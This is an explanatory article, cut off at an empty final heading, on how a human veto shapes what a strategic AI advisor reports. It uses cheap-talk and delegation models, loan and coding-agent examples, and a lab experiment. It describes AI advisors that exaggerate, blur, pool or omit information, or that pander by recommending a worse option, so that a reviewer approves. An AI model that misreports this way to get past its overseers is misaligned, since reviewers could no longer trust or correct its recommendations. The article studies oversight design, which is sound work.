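# How a human veto changes what a strategic AI advisor reports

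## What a veto is and why an advisor might misreport

Under a human veto, an AI system recommends an action and a person has to approve it before anything happens. People use the system (the advisor) because it usually knows more about the case than the person approving the action (the reviewer). The reviewer is there because the advisor may be wrong, or may lean towards outcomes that the reviewer would not choose. Most of the theory comes from economists, who have studied the same arrangement between people since the 1980s, with legislative committees, company managers and doctors as the advisors.

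Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend amounts for home-improvement loans of up to €100,000. The AI reads the applicant's bank statements, tax returns and credit history and recommends an amount. A loan officer, who has ten minutes and a summary page, approves or rejects it. If she rejects it, the applicant gets no loan; this fallback is called the default. The AI aims about €5,000 above the amount the officer would choose if she had read the whole file, because its vendor earns a fee on every euro lent. The officer knows about this bias but doesn't know what is in the file. Does her power to reject the recommendation lead the AI to reveal more of the file's contents, or less?

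A padded recommendation risks a refusal, and the vendor loses the whole fee if the officer refuses, so the veto gives the AI a reason to stay close to what she would accept. But what she would accept depends on her beliefs about the applicant, and the AI supplies most of those beliefs, so the veto also gives it a reason to shade the report. If the bank simply paid out whatever the AI chose, the AI would have nobody to persuade and no reason to do this.

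### Three decision rights

Full delegation, free choice and a veto differ in what the reviewer may do after hearing the advisor. Under full delegation, the bank lends the amount the AI chooses and the loan officer has no say. Under free choice, she reads the recommendation and then lends whatever she likes, such as €40,000 when the AI recommends €70,000. Under a veto, she can lend either the recommended €70,000 or nothing.

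*Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) compares full delegation, free choice by the human, and a veto. Full delegation uses everything the advisor knows but produces actions that are too high. Free choice produces actions that are right on average but based on imprecise reports. A veto has both faults, but it can still do less harm than either alternative if both faults are small.

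Under a veto, the AI blurs its reports when the default, refusal, is a serious option. Suppose a fully informed officer would lend an applicant €4,000, but the AI wants the loan to be €9,000. If the officer knew the truth, she would refuse, because approving would miss her preferred amount by €5,000 and refusing would miss it by only €4,000. To get the loan approved, the AI has to make refusing this applicant look like a real mistake. It doesn't need to do this for an applicant good for €60,000, because no sensible officer would refuse a €65,000 loan when the alternative is lending nothing. Lubensky and Schmidbauer study a medical version, in which a patient can decline a treatment but can't prescribe another, and the doctor earns more by treating more. The doctor misdiagnoses to avoid a refusal, and the misdiagnosis can do more harm than the overtreatment.

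Most policies use the phrase "human override", which can mean either a veto or free choice. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems as it stood in July 2026. Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The stop button is a veto because it brings the system to rest in a safe state, which is the default. Disregarding an output and deciding the case afresh is free choice. The article does not specify which of the two a loan officer should have once she has rejected the system's output. The rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That list includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's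 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) also treats a user's power to take an action as equivalent to the power to veto it. This is right for a yes-or-no decision. If the only options are to merge a code change or leave the code alone, a reviewer who can reject the change already has both options. The two powers differ when actions come in degrees, as with the size of a loan, a dose, or a patch that the reviewer could rewrite. In practice, the difference is whether the reviewer can choose another action after saying no.

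### "Strategic" without intent

The argument so far doesn't require the AI to have intentions, and "wants" and "aims" are shorthand. Here, an advisor is strategic if what it reports depends on the effects of reporting it. This can happen in several ways.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The paper's example is a thermostat. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a loan model with fixed weights won't respond to a stricter officer. But if the vendor retrains it every quarter on which recommendations officers approved, the model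 and the retraining together do respond, and the officer receives the retrained model's recommendations.

Even a simple learning program can learn to misreport. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) use one as the advisor. The program keeps a table of how well each message has done in each situation and sends the more successful messages more often. It has no model of the reviewer and no concept of deceit, but it still learns to exaggerate when its payoff favours higher actions than the reviewer would choose.

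An advisor can also be biased without anyone intending it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) describe a coding agent that reports its confidence before an engineer decides whether to give it a task. They note that tuning a model on human feedback can bias it towards revenue or engagement, even if nobody specified that goal. Immorlica and colleagues attribute a similar bias to how developers evaluate chatbots. Helpfulness scores are based on the conversation, before anyone knows how the advice turned out, so they can over-reward advice that sounds convincing or suggests something new.

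The definition also excludes simple error. If a loan model overestimates incomes because its training data were bad, and no feedback from approvals reaches it or its vendor, then taking away the officer's veto, or giving her free choice, will not change what the model reports. Decision rights affect reports only where something connects the reports to their consequences, such as training, a prompt that describes the payoffs, or a vendor watching its approval rate.

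### Lying, vagueness and omission

"Misreporting" covers three failures. The AI lies if it gives the applicant's monthly income as €5,000 when the file lists €4,000. It is vague if it calls the applicant "comfortably within range", which is also true of thousands of others with very different finances. It omits information if every figure in its summary is correct but the summary leaves out the applicant's second mortgage.

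They need different remedies. A spot check against the file catches a lie, and a compulsory field for other debts catches that particular omission, but neither does much about "comfortably within range". *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* draws a similar distinction between models in which the advisor can withhold information but not lie, because the reviewer can verify whatever it discloses, and models in which it can send any message. Omission can be as damaging as lying. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which the AI gives only accurate information, chosen for how helpful it seems at the time, and a rational user ends up no better off for having consulted it.

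### How much an advisor with a small bias can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of vagueness. It is a model of cheap talk, which means that messages have no direct effect on payoffs, the reviewer can't verify them, and the same messages are available whatever the truth is. It also assumes that the reviewer can choose freely after hearing the message and does what seems best.

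In the simplest version, the truth, or state, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For the bank, 0 stands for €0 and 1 for €100,000, and the state is the amount that a fully informed officer would lend. The officer's loss is the squared distance between the amount she lends and the state. The AI's loss is the squared distance between that amount and a target equal to the state plus b, where b is the AI's bias. A bias of €5,000 makes b = 0.05.

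Fully honest reporting quickly breaks down. Suppose the officer believed every report and lent exactly the amount reported. If an applicant can repay €40,000, the AI aims for a loan of €45,000, so it reports €45,000. An officer who notices this subtracts €5,000 from every report, which brings the loan back to €40,000 and gives the AI a reason to report €50,000. If she then subtracts €10,000, it reports €55,000. Whatever fixed amount she subtracts from precise figures, the AI does better by inflating its report a little more than that, so no way of interpreting precise figures is stable.

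Coarse reports can be stable because they make small exaggerations impossible. If the AI can usefully convey only "low", "middle" or "high", moving an applicant up a category raises the loan by tens of thousands of euros, which for most applicants puts it far above the AI's preferred amount.

What fixes the boundaries between categories is the applicant who sits exactly on one. At a boundary t the AI must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. If it strictly preferred the upper one, it would also use the upper one for applicants slightly below t, and t would not be the boundary. Its ideal action there is t + b, so t + b has to lie halfway between the two actions that the reports would produce. The officer, knowing only that the state lies in some interval, takes the midpoint. If the interval below t has length L₁ and the interval above it has length L₂, her two actions are t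 − L₁/2 and t + L₂/2, and halfway between them is t + (L₂ − L₁)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives

L₂ = L₁ + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) works through this derivation with a language model as the advisor. With b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals of length x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 have to add up to 1, so x = 0.133. Four intervals would need 4x + 1.2 = 1, which makes x negative, so there can be at most three messages.

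| Report | State lies between | Officer's action | Contribution to her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.0002 |
| Middle | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.0031 |
| High | 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 | 0.0126 |

The upper boundary satisfies the condition. For an applicant at that boundary, who can repay €46,700, the AI's target is €51,700. Reporting "middle" leads to €30,000 and reporting "high" leads to €73,300, each about €21,700 from the target.

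The last column uses the standard fact that guessing the midpoint of an interval of length L gives an average squared error of L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval contributes L³/12 to the officer's loss. The total is about 0.0159. Its square root is 0.126, so a lean of €5,000 leaves her with a typical error of about €12,600. If she ignored the AI and lent everyone €50,000, her loss would be 0.0833, a typical error of about €28,900, so she gains from listening. Nearly four fifths of the remaining loss comes from the "high" report, which is the least precise and covers more than half of all applicants, including those who receive the largest loans.

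The officer knows what "high" covers and lends the right amount on average. But she lacks detail, which raises the AI's expected loss as well as her own. The AI's expected loss is the officer's 0.0159 plus b², or 0.0184. If it could have committed to full honesty before seeing the file, and she had believed it, its loss would have been only b², or 0.0025. It can't commit, because once it has seen the file, it always gains by exaggerating a little.

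A smaller bias lets more through, which is Crawford and Sobel's general result. At b = 0.01 seven messages survive and the officer's loss is 0.0033; at b = 0.12 there are two and the loss is 0.0352. From b = 0.25 upwards nothing informative survives at all. (Part of their proof that such partitions exist was faulty. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

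The two sides can use at most three messages, but they may use fewer. Wolitzky (2024) stresses in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course notes that a "babbling" equilibrium always exists: if the officer ignores the reports, the AI has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, she is right to ignore them. A two-message equilibrium also exists, with its boundary at 0.4. The usual reason for working with the most informative equilibrium is that both sides lose least under it. Wolitzky also gives a subtler argument. An advisor known to lean high ought to be believable when it admits that a case is the weakest possible. In the two-message equilibrium, the weakest applicant gets €20,000 where the AI aims at €5,000, so the AI would rather admit that the right amount is zero, and the equilibrium does not hold. With three messages, that applicant gets €6,700, and the AI gains nothing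 by admitting this.

These numbers may not carry over to a real AI advisor, because the model assumes a state that varies smoothly. In an example of Wolitzky's, the state takes only the values 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. Honesty fails there at a bias of 3/16, because passing the weakest case off as the next one up brings the action closer to the advisor's ideal. With a bias below ⅛, half the gap between neighbouring cases, even the smallest lie overshoots the ideal and leaves the action further from it than the truth would, so the advisor can still be fully honest. The bank's AI, with a bias of 0.05, would therefore report truthfully if the applicants themselves came in such well-separated grades, but redesigning the form would not make them do so.

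The other doubt is whether an AI advisor ever reaches the equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues prove that for their learning advisor, no outcome is stable once preferences differ, including Crawford and Sobel's partitions. In their simulations, the advisor gives the highest states the same report and keeps inflating its reports of the lower ones. Its code never stops changing but reveals nearly everything, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium. That result depends on the reviewer always knowing the advisor's current code, which would be hard for a loan officer. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models, the models mostly reported the truth plus their bias, so a reviewer who knows the bias can subtract it. The three-message result is therefore best read as describing how much an advisor reveals once both sides have fully adjusted to each other, and a newly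 installed advisor may well reveal more.

The bank's officer, however, has only a veto rather than free choice, and the calculation changes when the only alternative to the recommended loan is no loan. The designer of the arrangement has to work out whether a veto does better than full delegation or free choice, given this bias and this default. Much depends on the kind of bias. An AI biased mainly toward getting approval will distort its reports differently from one biased toward slightly bigger loans, and even an unbiased AI may shade its reports if it and the officer have seen different evidence. A veto that the officer would never use changes nothing, so the designer has to ask whether her threat to refuse is believable and whether officers in practice check recommendations or click through them. The designer also has to test the particular AI for distortion and set up a review procedure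 that rewards honest reports more than padded ones.

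## Choosing between a veto, full delegation and free choice

Suppose that when the loan officer rejects a recommendation, the bank pays out a standard loan of €40,000 instead of lending nothing. The rest of the example is unchanged, so on the scale from 0 to 1 the default is now 0.4 and the bias b is still 0.05.

Middling defaults like this occur wherever a budget or service continues at a basic level after a refusal. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) gives an American example. An appropriations act for 2006 set aside $340 million for a system that records foreign visitors, but withheld $160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan. If the committees rejected the plan, the project would still have $180 million.

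### Why the AI blurs its reports near the default

For most applicants, the AI loses nothing by revealing how much they can repay. If an applicant can repay €20,000, the AI recommends its own target of €25,000. The officer can work out that this is €5,000 too much, but she approves it because the standard loan would be €20,000 too much. Under free choice she would trim the loan to €20,000, but a veto doesn't let her do that.

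Candour fails near €40,000, as it did for applicants who should get the smallest loans when the default was no loan. If the right amount for an applicant is between €35,000 and €45,000, the standard loan is closer to it than the AI's target is, so an officer who knew the right amount would reject the recommendation.

The problem then extends to stronger applicants. Suppose the AI were candid about applicants good for €45,000 or more, so that it recommended €51,000 only for an applicant good for €46,000. It would also want to recommend €51,000 for an applicant good for €44,000, because €51,000 is closer to the €49,000 it wants for that applicant than the alternative of €40,000 is. If enough weaker applicants got the same recommendation, the officer would do better to reject it. Lubensky and Schmidbauer prove that the AI can't be candid about any applicant good for between €35,000 and €55,000,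 a range four times as wide as the bias. Within that range it has to give different applicants the same recommendation, which economists call pooling. The most informative form of pooling uses three round figures.

| Applicant is good for | AI recommends | What the officer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Less than €35,000 | €5,000 more than that | The exact amount |
| €35,000 to €40,000 | €40,000 | Only the range |
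| €40,000 to €50,000 | €50,000 | Only the range |
| €50,000 to €55,000 | €60,000 | Only the range |
| More than €55,000 | €5,000 more than that | The exact amount |

Neither the AI nor the officer gains by departing from this pattern. For an applicant good for €40,000, the AI's target is €45,000, and for one good for €50,000, it is €55,000. Each target is halfway between the two neighbouring recommendations. At €55,000 the target is €60,000, so the AI can resume candid reporting there without a jump in its recommendations. When the officer sees €50,000, she knows that the applicant is good for €45,000 on average, and she is just willing to approve. When she sees €60,000, she expects €52,500 and approves readily. If she saw a figure outside the pattern, such as €47,000, she would take the applicant to be good for about €40,000 and reject the recommendation, so the AI never sends one.

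She therefore approves every recommendation that reaches her. The veto still changes what the AI reports about one applicant in five, so a bank can't judge its effect from her approval rate alone.

### What each arrangement costs

Lubensky and Schmidbauer split the reviewer's expected loss into the square of the average excess and the variance of the excess, where the excess is how far the action lies above what she wants. Under full delegation every loan is exactly 0.05 too large, so the variance is zero and the loss is b², or 0.0025. Under free choice the average excess is zero, but the reports are so coarse that the variance is 0.0159, as in the three-message calculation.

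The veto keeps the full average excess of 0.05 and adds some variance. Among the pooled applicants, the excess is spread evenly between 0 and 2b, so its average squared distance from b is b²/3. The pooled range has width 4b. Multiplying the two gives (4/3)b³, and the officer's loss is

b² + (4/3)b³ = 0.0025 + 0.00017 ≈ 0.00267.

In euros, the typical error is €12,600 under free choice, €5,000 under full delegation and €5,160 under the veto. At this bias, whether to give the officer free choice matters far more than whether to choose a veto or full delegation. The last two differ by only €160, which could easily be outweighed by something the model leaves out, such as mistakes by the AI. The AI in this model always knows the right amount, so the officer can protect the bank only against the AI's bias.

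A larger bias widens the gap. At b = 0.2 the losses are 0.0608 under free choice, 0.0507 under the veto and 0.04 under full delegation. Free choice doesn't produce a smaller loss than full delegation until the bias passes about 0.29. By then the AI's reports carry no information in equilibrium, so the officer does best to lend everyone €50,000.

These figures assume that the officer wants what the bank wants. Suppose instead the bank disciplines her for loans that go bad but never for turning away good business, so she prefers loans €5,000 smaller than the bank does. Her target and the AI's are now €10,000 apart. The pooled range widens to €35,000 to €75,000, the variance rises eightfold, and the bank's loss rises to 0.0038. The AI's bias is no larger than before, but the officer now thinks the standard loan suits more applicants, and the AI gives vague reports on all of them.

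Weakening a person's other reasons to refuse advice can make the advisor's reports more accurate. In Lubensky and Schmidbauer's medical application, a patient who pays for treatment has a financial reason to refuse it, besides any doubts about the diagnosis. Insurance partly removes that reason. The average amount of treatment stays the same because it depends on the doctor's bias, but the doctor needs to misdiagnose less often to prevent a refusal, and both doctor and patient are better off. A bank could get the same effect by changing how it judges its officers.

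### Moving the default

The size of the standard loan does not affect the officer's loss as long as the loan is between €5,000 and €85,000. The pooled range moves with the standard loan and causes the same loss, (4/3)b³, wherever it sits. Near the ends of the scale, the loss does depend on the size of the standard loan.

When the default is no loan, the officer is tempted to refuse only the applicants who can repay the least. The AI recommends €5,000 for everyone who can repay less than that, €15,000 for everyone between €5,000 and €10,000, and its own target amount for the rest. The loss falls to b² + (2/3)b³, or 0.00258. If the default were so bad that the officer would never choose it, the veto would be equivalent to full delegation.

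At the top of the scale the veto starts to help. Let the bank pay €95,000 after a rejection. The AI now recommends its target for every applicant good for less than €90,000, and the officer approves, because €95,000 would be even further above the right amount. For the best tenth of applicants the AI recommends €95,000. It would like to go higher, but the officer would reject the higher figure and the applicant would get €95,000 anyway. For these applicants the loan is now right on average and never more than €5,000 out. The officer's loss is

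b² − (4/3)b³ ≈ 0.00233.

Mylovanov shows that, in this setting, she can't do better under any other rule for turning the AI's reports into loans without payments or lotteries. The best default is 1 − b, where b is the AI's bias, so for an AI that leans by €12,000 it would be €88,000. More generally, he proves that a veto with a well-chosen default can reproduce the outcome of any such rule, as long as the advisor always leans in the same direction.

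| Arrangement, with b = 0.05 | Applicants whose reports the AI blurs | Officer's loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | All | 0.0159 | €12,600 |
| Full delegation | None | 0.0025 | €5,000 |
| Veto, default of no loan | €0 to €10,000 | 0.00258 | €5,080 |
| Veto, default of €40,000 | €35,000 to €55,000 | 0.00267 | €5,160 |
| Veto, default of €95,000 | €90,000 to €100,000 | 0.00233 | €4,830 |

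Whether the veto beats full delegation depends on the default, so what follows a "no" deserves as much thought in designing a review step as who may say it. The best default here is a generous loan, close to what an AI with an upward lean prefers, although one might expect it to be something the advisor dislikes. It works because the officer is never tempted to veto a moderate recommendation to get it.

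No bank would adopt a rule under which a rejection triggers a €95,000 loan. The officer in the model never rejects anything by mistake, but a real one eventually would, and the bank would then lend €95,000 to someone who can repay only €10,000. The bank could get the same benefit by letting the AI lend up to €95,000 on its own authority. Mylovanov compares the two methods and finds that the veto has an advantage when nobody can list the permitted actions beforehand. A loan ceiling is easy to write, but it is much harder to say in advance which software patches or treatment plans are acceptable. With a veto, the designer has to specify only what happens after a rejection.

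Mylovanov finds that giving the officer more options after a rejection undermines this result, though it may seem safer. Suppose that on rejecting a recommendation she could pay either €95,000 or €50,000. She would infer from a candid recommendation of €54,000 that the applicant is good for €49,000, so she would overrule it and pay €50,000. She would likewise overrule every candid recommendation between €50,000 and €60,000, and the AI would stop being candid in that range. Each extra option makes the veto a little more like free choice, which leads the AI to give vague recommendations.

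Designers also need to distinguish what happens after a rejection from what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. Britain's parliament has two procedures for reviewing delegated legislation. The affirmative procedure requires Parliament to approve a measure explicitly, while under the negative procedure a measure becomes law unless Parliament disapproves it within 40 days. A "no" has the same effect under both, so in this model they are the same veto. Their results differ only when the reviewer is busy or inattentive, which the model doesn't allow for. The model also doesn't cover a bank that passes rejected cases to a senior underwriter who reads the whole file, because the outcome of a rejection would then depend on the applicant.

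### Why economists disagreed about vetoes

The first formal case for a veto came from the study of legislatures. In the late nineteenth century, the US House of Representatives increasingly used procedures that stopped members from amending a committee's bill, so they could only accept it or keep the existing law. This is puzzling because the majority that lost the right to amend also controlled the rules. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) argues that the House got better information in return. If members can rewrite a bill, a committee that leans one way will draft it to limit what they can infer from it. The committee may also not study the subject, since its findings would have little influence on the result. A take-it-or-leave-it vote gives it more reason to study and lets the House infer more from the bill. In the paper's model, the House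 gains from giving up amendments unless its preferences differ sharply from the committee's or expertise is very hard to acquire.

The point about effort doesn't apply to the bank example, because the AI has already read the file. For an advisor that has to decide how much to investigate, it would be a reason against free choice.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, revisited the argument and found a more informative pattern of proposals, the one with three round figures. They too concluded that a veto transmits more information than free choice when all the committee's members lean the same way. They also found that this gain outweighs the loss from the committee's lean, however far its preferences are from the legislature's. But when advisors lean in opposite directions, the legislature can learn everything under free choice by playing one off against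 the other, while a veto always loses some information.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that, compared with full delegation, keeping a veto usually hurts the person who keeps it unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This doesn't contradict the legislative papers, which compared the veto with free choice. The bank's numbers fit both findings, since the loss under a veto (0.00267) is far below the loss under free choice (0.0159) and a little above the loss under full delegation (0.0025). Mylovanov restates Dessein's condition for the uniform case, where full delegation is better whenever the bias is at most a third of the distance between the default and the top of the scale. With a default of €40,000, that limit is €20,000. Above it, the veto can be better if the reviewer isn't too averse to occasional large errors.

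Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disagrees with Dessein. His examples are a manager who needs approval for an investment and a school district that must put its budget to the voters. In his model, a veto beats full delegation at any feasible level of conflict, provided that the veto makes the agent shelve poor proposals he would otherwise carry out and that such proposals are common enough.

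Marino and Mylovanov trace the disagreement to the default, which is low in Marino's model and higher in Dessein's. Lubensky and Schmidbauer attribute it instead to how often each kind of case comes up. When they keep Dessein's default and change only the mix of cases, the veto does better.

In the bank example, applicants good for between €35,000 and €40,000 get the standard loan under the veto. This suits them better than the AI's target would, with an average squared error one third of that under full delegation. Applicants between €40,000 and €55,000 do worse than under full delegation because the AI blurs its reports about them. The veto beats full delegation overall if the share of applicants between €35,000 and €40,000 exceeds half the share between €40,000 and €50,000 plus twice the share between €50,000 and €55,000. When all amounts are equally likely, the three shares are 5%, 10%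 and 5%, and the veto loses. It would win if the lowest band held more than 15% of applicants and the other two shares stayed the same.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer's argument is more convincing for Dessein's default, but the choice of default matters too, since moving it to €95,000 reverses the result even though the applicants stay the same. A designer could start by asking how often the default is roughly the right outcome. If a coding agent proposes a change to every file it reads, but most files need none, a veto that leaves the code alone should do well, for the reason Marino gives. If nearly every file does need a change, and the only doubt is how large it should be, Dessein's conclusion is the safer guide.

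All these models except Marino's, whose setting is less specific, assume that the outcome the advisor wants depends on the facts. Hu and Lei's *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* considers an advisor that wants the same outcome whatever the facts are. With that advisor, some form of veto is the best arrangement available if the reviewer is more risk-averse than the advisor about departures from the status quo.

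### The same veto can work in several ways

The loss of 0.00267 is for the most informative equilibrium under a veto, but there are many others. Under free choice, the first boundary between messages determines all the rest, whereas Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that under a veto, a continuum of second boundaries can be consistent with the same first one, and a continuum of third boundaries with each of those. Gilligan and Krehbiel disagreed with Krishna and Morgan largely about which equilibrium to look at.

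Some of the alternatives suit the officer better. Suppose the default stays at €40,000 and she also rejects anything above €95,000. The AI then recommends €95,000 for everyone good for more than €90,000, as it did when the default was €95,000. The gain at the top exactly offsets the harm from the blurring around €40,000, so her loss is 0.0025, the same as under full delegation. Lubensky and Schmidbauer use this example to qualify their own support for Dessein. If the default is no loan and the cap is still €95,000, the blurring at the bottom does only half as much harm and her loss is 0.00242. The bank's veto then beats full delegation without any strange default.

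An officer probably could not keep this up. She has to reject a recommendation of €98,000 and lend the applicant €40,000, or nothing. That is reasonable only if she thinks the high figure comes from a weak applicant. She can hold this belief in the model because the AI never sends such a figure, so she never sees evidence against it. But if she took the recommendation at face value, she would approve it, and the AI would learn to recommend more.

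Written rules might help the two sides settle on a good equilibrium. Mylovanov cites a case where NASA and Congress wrote down how they expected a funding law to work in practice. A bank could likewise tell both the vendor and its officers that recommendations above €95,000 will be rejected. If the system then enforced the limit automatically, the bank would have a ceiling again and no longer depend on what the officer believes.

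### A laboratory test

People may never reach any of these equilibria. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2018, *American Political Science Review*) reports the first laboratory comparison of a veto with free choice. The main experiment used 320 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it only to the advisors. The reviewer earned most if the final action matched that number, and an advisor earned most if the action was 10 points away from it, or 20 points in other sessions. Under free choice, the reviewer heard the advisors and picked any action. Under the veto, she chose between one advisor's proposal and a default of 50. The veto sessions always had two advisors. The one who made the proposal earned most from an action above the number, while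 the other could only comment and earned most from an action the same distance below it. The experiment therefore did not directly test a lone advisor facing a veto, which is the bank's situation.

The reviewers' average losses, in squared points, were as follows (dividing by 10,000 gives the scale used for the bank).

| Arrangement | Bias of 10 | Bias of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice, one advisor | 134 | 383 |
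| Free choice, two opposed advisors | 94 | 307 |
| Veto, two opposed advisors | 131 | 368 |

In theory, the veto should have beaten free choice with a single advisor by a wide margin. At biases of 10 and 20, the predicted losses are 308 and 608 for free choice with one advisor, and 73 and 187 for the veto, even in the less optimistic of the two equilibria that Battaglini and colleagues considered. In the laboratory, the two arrangements performed almost equally, with no statistically significant difference at either bias. Free choice with two advisors did better than the veto at both biases, but the evidence is weak. The difference was marginally significant at a bias of 10 (p = 0.057) and not significant at 20, and each test compared four sessions with four.

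This is partly because single advisors under free choice revealed much more than the equilibrium predicts, as participants in such experiments usually do. Language models did something similar when Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested them. If AI advisors keep doing this, the loss from free choice will be smaller than the figure of 0.0159 suggests, and much of the argument for limiting the reviewer's choices will no longer hold.

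The veto also did worse than predicted. Advisors with the right to propose mostly asked for what they wanted, with 70% of proposals at a bias of 10 and 53% at a bias of 20 falling within half a point of the advisor's own target. Reviewers accepted nearly every proposal below the default of 50. They rejected more than half of those between 50 and 70 at a bias of 10, and more than half of those between 50 and 90 at a bias of 20. Both ranges run from the default to twice the bias above it, which is where candid proposals are unsafe in the model. In the one-advisor model, the advisor foresees the rejection and makes a less informative proposal. The students often made the candid proposal anyway, and the reviewer fell back on 50. At a bias of 20, 44% of rounds ended at the default.

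The experiment did not include full delegation. If the upward-leaning advisor had decided alone and always chosen its favourite action, up to the limit of 100, the reviewers' losses would have been about 93 and 347. Both are lower than the losses under the veto, which is consistent with Dessein.

Under free choice, having two advisors instead of one made no significant difference to reviewers' earnings. The advisors exaggerated in opposite directions, and their messages were on average 48 points apart at the smaller bias and 75 at the larger. Reviewers tended to ignore both conflicting messages and choose 50, the best guess without any advice. Battaglini and colleagues think the same confusion affected the veto sessions, where 50 was also the default.

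The form of the second opinion seems to matter. In further veto sessions, the commenting advisor gave a range for the number instead of a single figure, as in the main sessions. At a bias of 10, the reviewers' loss dropped from 131 to 75, significantly below the 134 for free choice with one advisor. At a bias of 20, their loss was 351, not significantly different from the 383 for free choice.

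## When the advisor mainly wants its recommendation approved

The bank's AI always wants a slightly larger loan than the officer does. Suppose instead that an advisor ranks the options exactly as the reviewer does, and the only difference between them is that the advisor gains nothing if she rejects them all. University departments are often in this position. A department and its dean both want to hire the best candidate, but the dean also thinks about what else the salary could pay for.

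Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) show in *Pandering to Persuade* that the reviewer's power to refuse can make such an advisor recommend the worse option, although it never prefers a worse option to a better one. They call this pandering. The advisor recommends the option that the reviewer is more likely to approve, even though it knows that both of them would be better off with the other one.

### The two-project example

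Che and colleagues illustrate this with two unnamed projects, which we can think of as two possible changes to a slow program. A coding agent can propose one of them to a software team's manager, who approves or rejects it. Project 1 is a rewrite, worth either 1 or 7. Project 2 is a patch, worth either 4 or 6. All four combinations are equally likely. The agent has tested both changes and knows their values, while the manager knows only the odds and can't check what the agent tells her. If she rejects the proposal, the team does other work worth b₀. The agent's score is the value of the change the team makes, or zero if she rejects the proposal.

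When b₀ is 5 or less, honesty is stable. If the agent always names the better change, a recommended rewrite must be worth 7, because a rewrite worth 1 is always worse than the patch. A recommended patch is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6, so it is worth 5 on average. The manager approves either recommendation and gets 6 on average.

Now let b₀ be 5.25. If the agent recommends honestly, a recommended rewrite is still worth more than the other work, but a recommended patch is worth only 5 on average, so the manager would reject every patch. The agent would then never propose a patch, because even a rewrite worth 1 scores more than a rejected patch. But if the agent always proposes the rewrite, rewrites are worth only 4 on average, and the manager would reject them too.

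The agent is still partly honest. It proposes the better change in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it sometimes proposes the worse one.

| Value of rewrite | Value of patch | Agent recommends | Manager approves | Agent's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Rewrite | Always | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | Rewrite | Always | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | Patch | A quarter of the time | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | Rewrite with probability 0.4, otherwise patch | Rewrite always, patch a quarter of the time | 1 |

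The approval rate of a quarter follows from the agent's incentives. When the values are 1 and 4, the agent will mix its recommendations only if both bring the same score on average. The rewrite is certain to score 1 and the patch averages 4 times its approval rate, so that rate must be ¼.

The probability of 0.4 comes from the manager's side. She will approve some patches and reject others only if a recommended patch is worth exactly as much to her as the other work. If the agent passes over a share p of the patches worth 4, the average recommended patch is worth

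(6 + 4(1 − p)) / (2 − p).

Setting this equal to 5.25 gives p = 0.4. The recommended rewrites now include some duds, but they are worth 6 on average, so she still approves them.

She hears "rewrite" 60% of the time and "patch" 40% of the time. Hearing "rewrite" is worth 6 to her and hearing "patch" is worth 5.25 whether she approves or not, so she expects 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5.25 = 5.7.

| Arrangement, with b₀ = 5.25 | Manager expects |
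|---|---|
| Always do the other work | 5.25 |
| Veto | 5.7 |
| No veto (full delegation) | 6 |
| Veto, if the agent's rankings stayed truthful | 6.125 |
| Manager knows both values | 6.3125 |

If the agent ranked the changes the same way with or without the veto, keeping the veto would gain the manager 0.125, because she could turn down patches that are worth less than the other work on average. But the agent changes its rankings in response to the veto, which lowers her payoff by 0.425, so she does better without it. Letting her choose freely between the patch and the rewrite wouldn't help, because she would never want to switch to the one the agent didn't recommend. After hearing "rewrite" she expects only 4.83 from the patch, and after hearing "patch" she knows that the rewrite is worth 1.

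Che and colleagues prove that full delegation is better for the manager than keeping the final say whenever pandering occurs but recommendations still have some influence. The manager is indifferent between approving and rejecting patches, so she would be no worse off approving all of them if the agent's reports stayed the same. But once she is bound to approve everything, the agent stops pandering and its reports improve, which leaves her better off.

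A better default can make her worse off. As b₀ rises from 5 to 5.5, the agent has to pass over more of the weak patches to keep the rest acceptable, and her expected value falls from 6 to 5.5. Above 5.5, the agent can no longer persuade her. It would have to recommend so many duds as rewrites that she would reject rewrites too, so she always takes the default. At b₀ = 5.6 she gets 5.6, although an agent she couldn't veto would give her 6. She doesn't get 6 again until the default is worth 6.

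### Why the agent favours the rewrite

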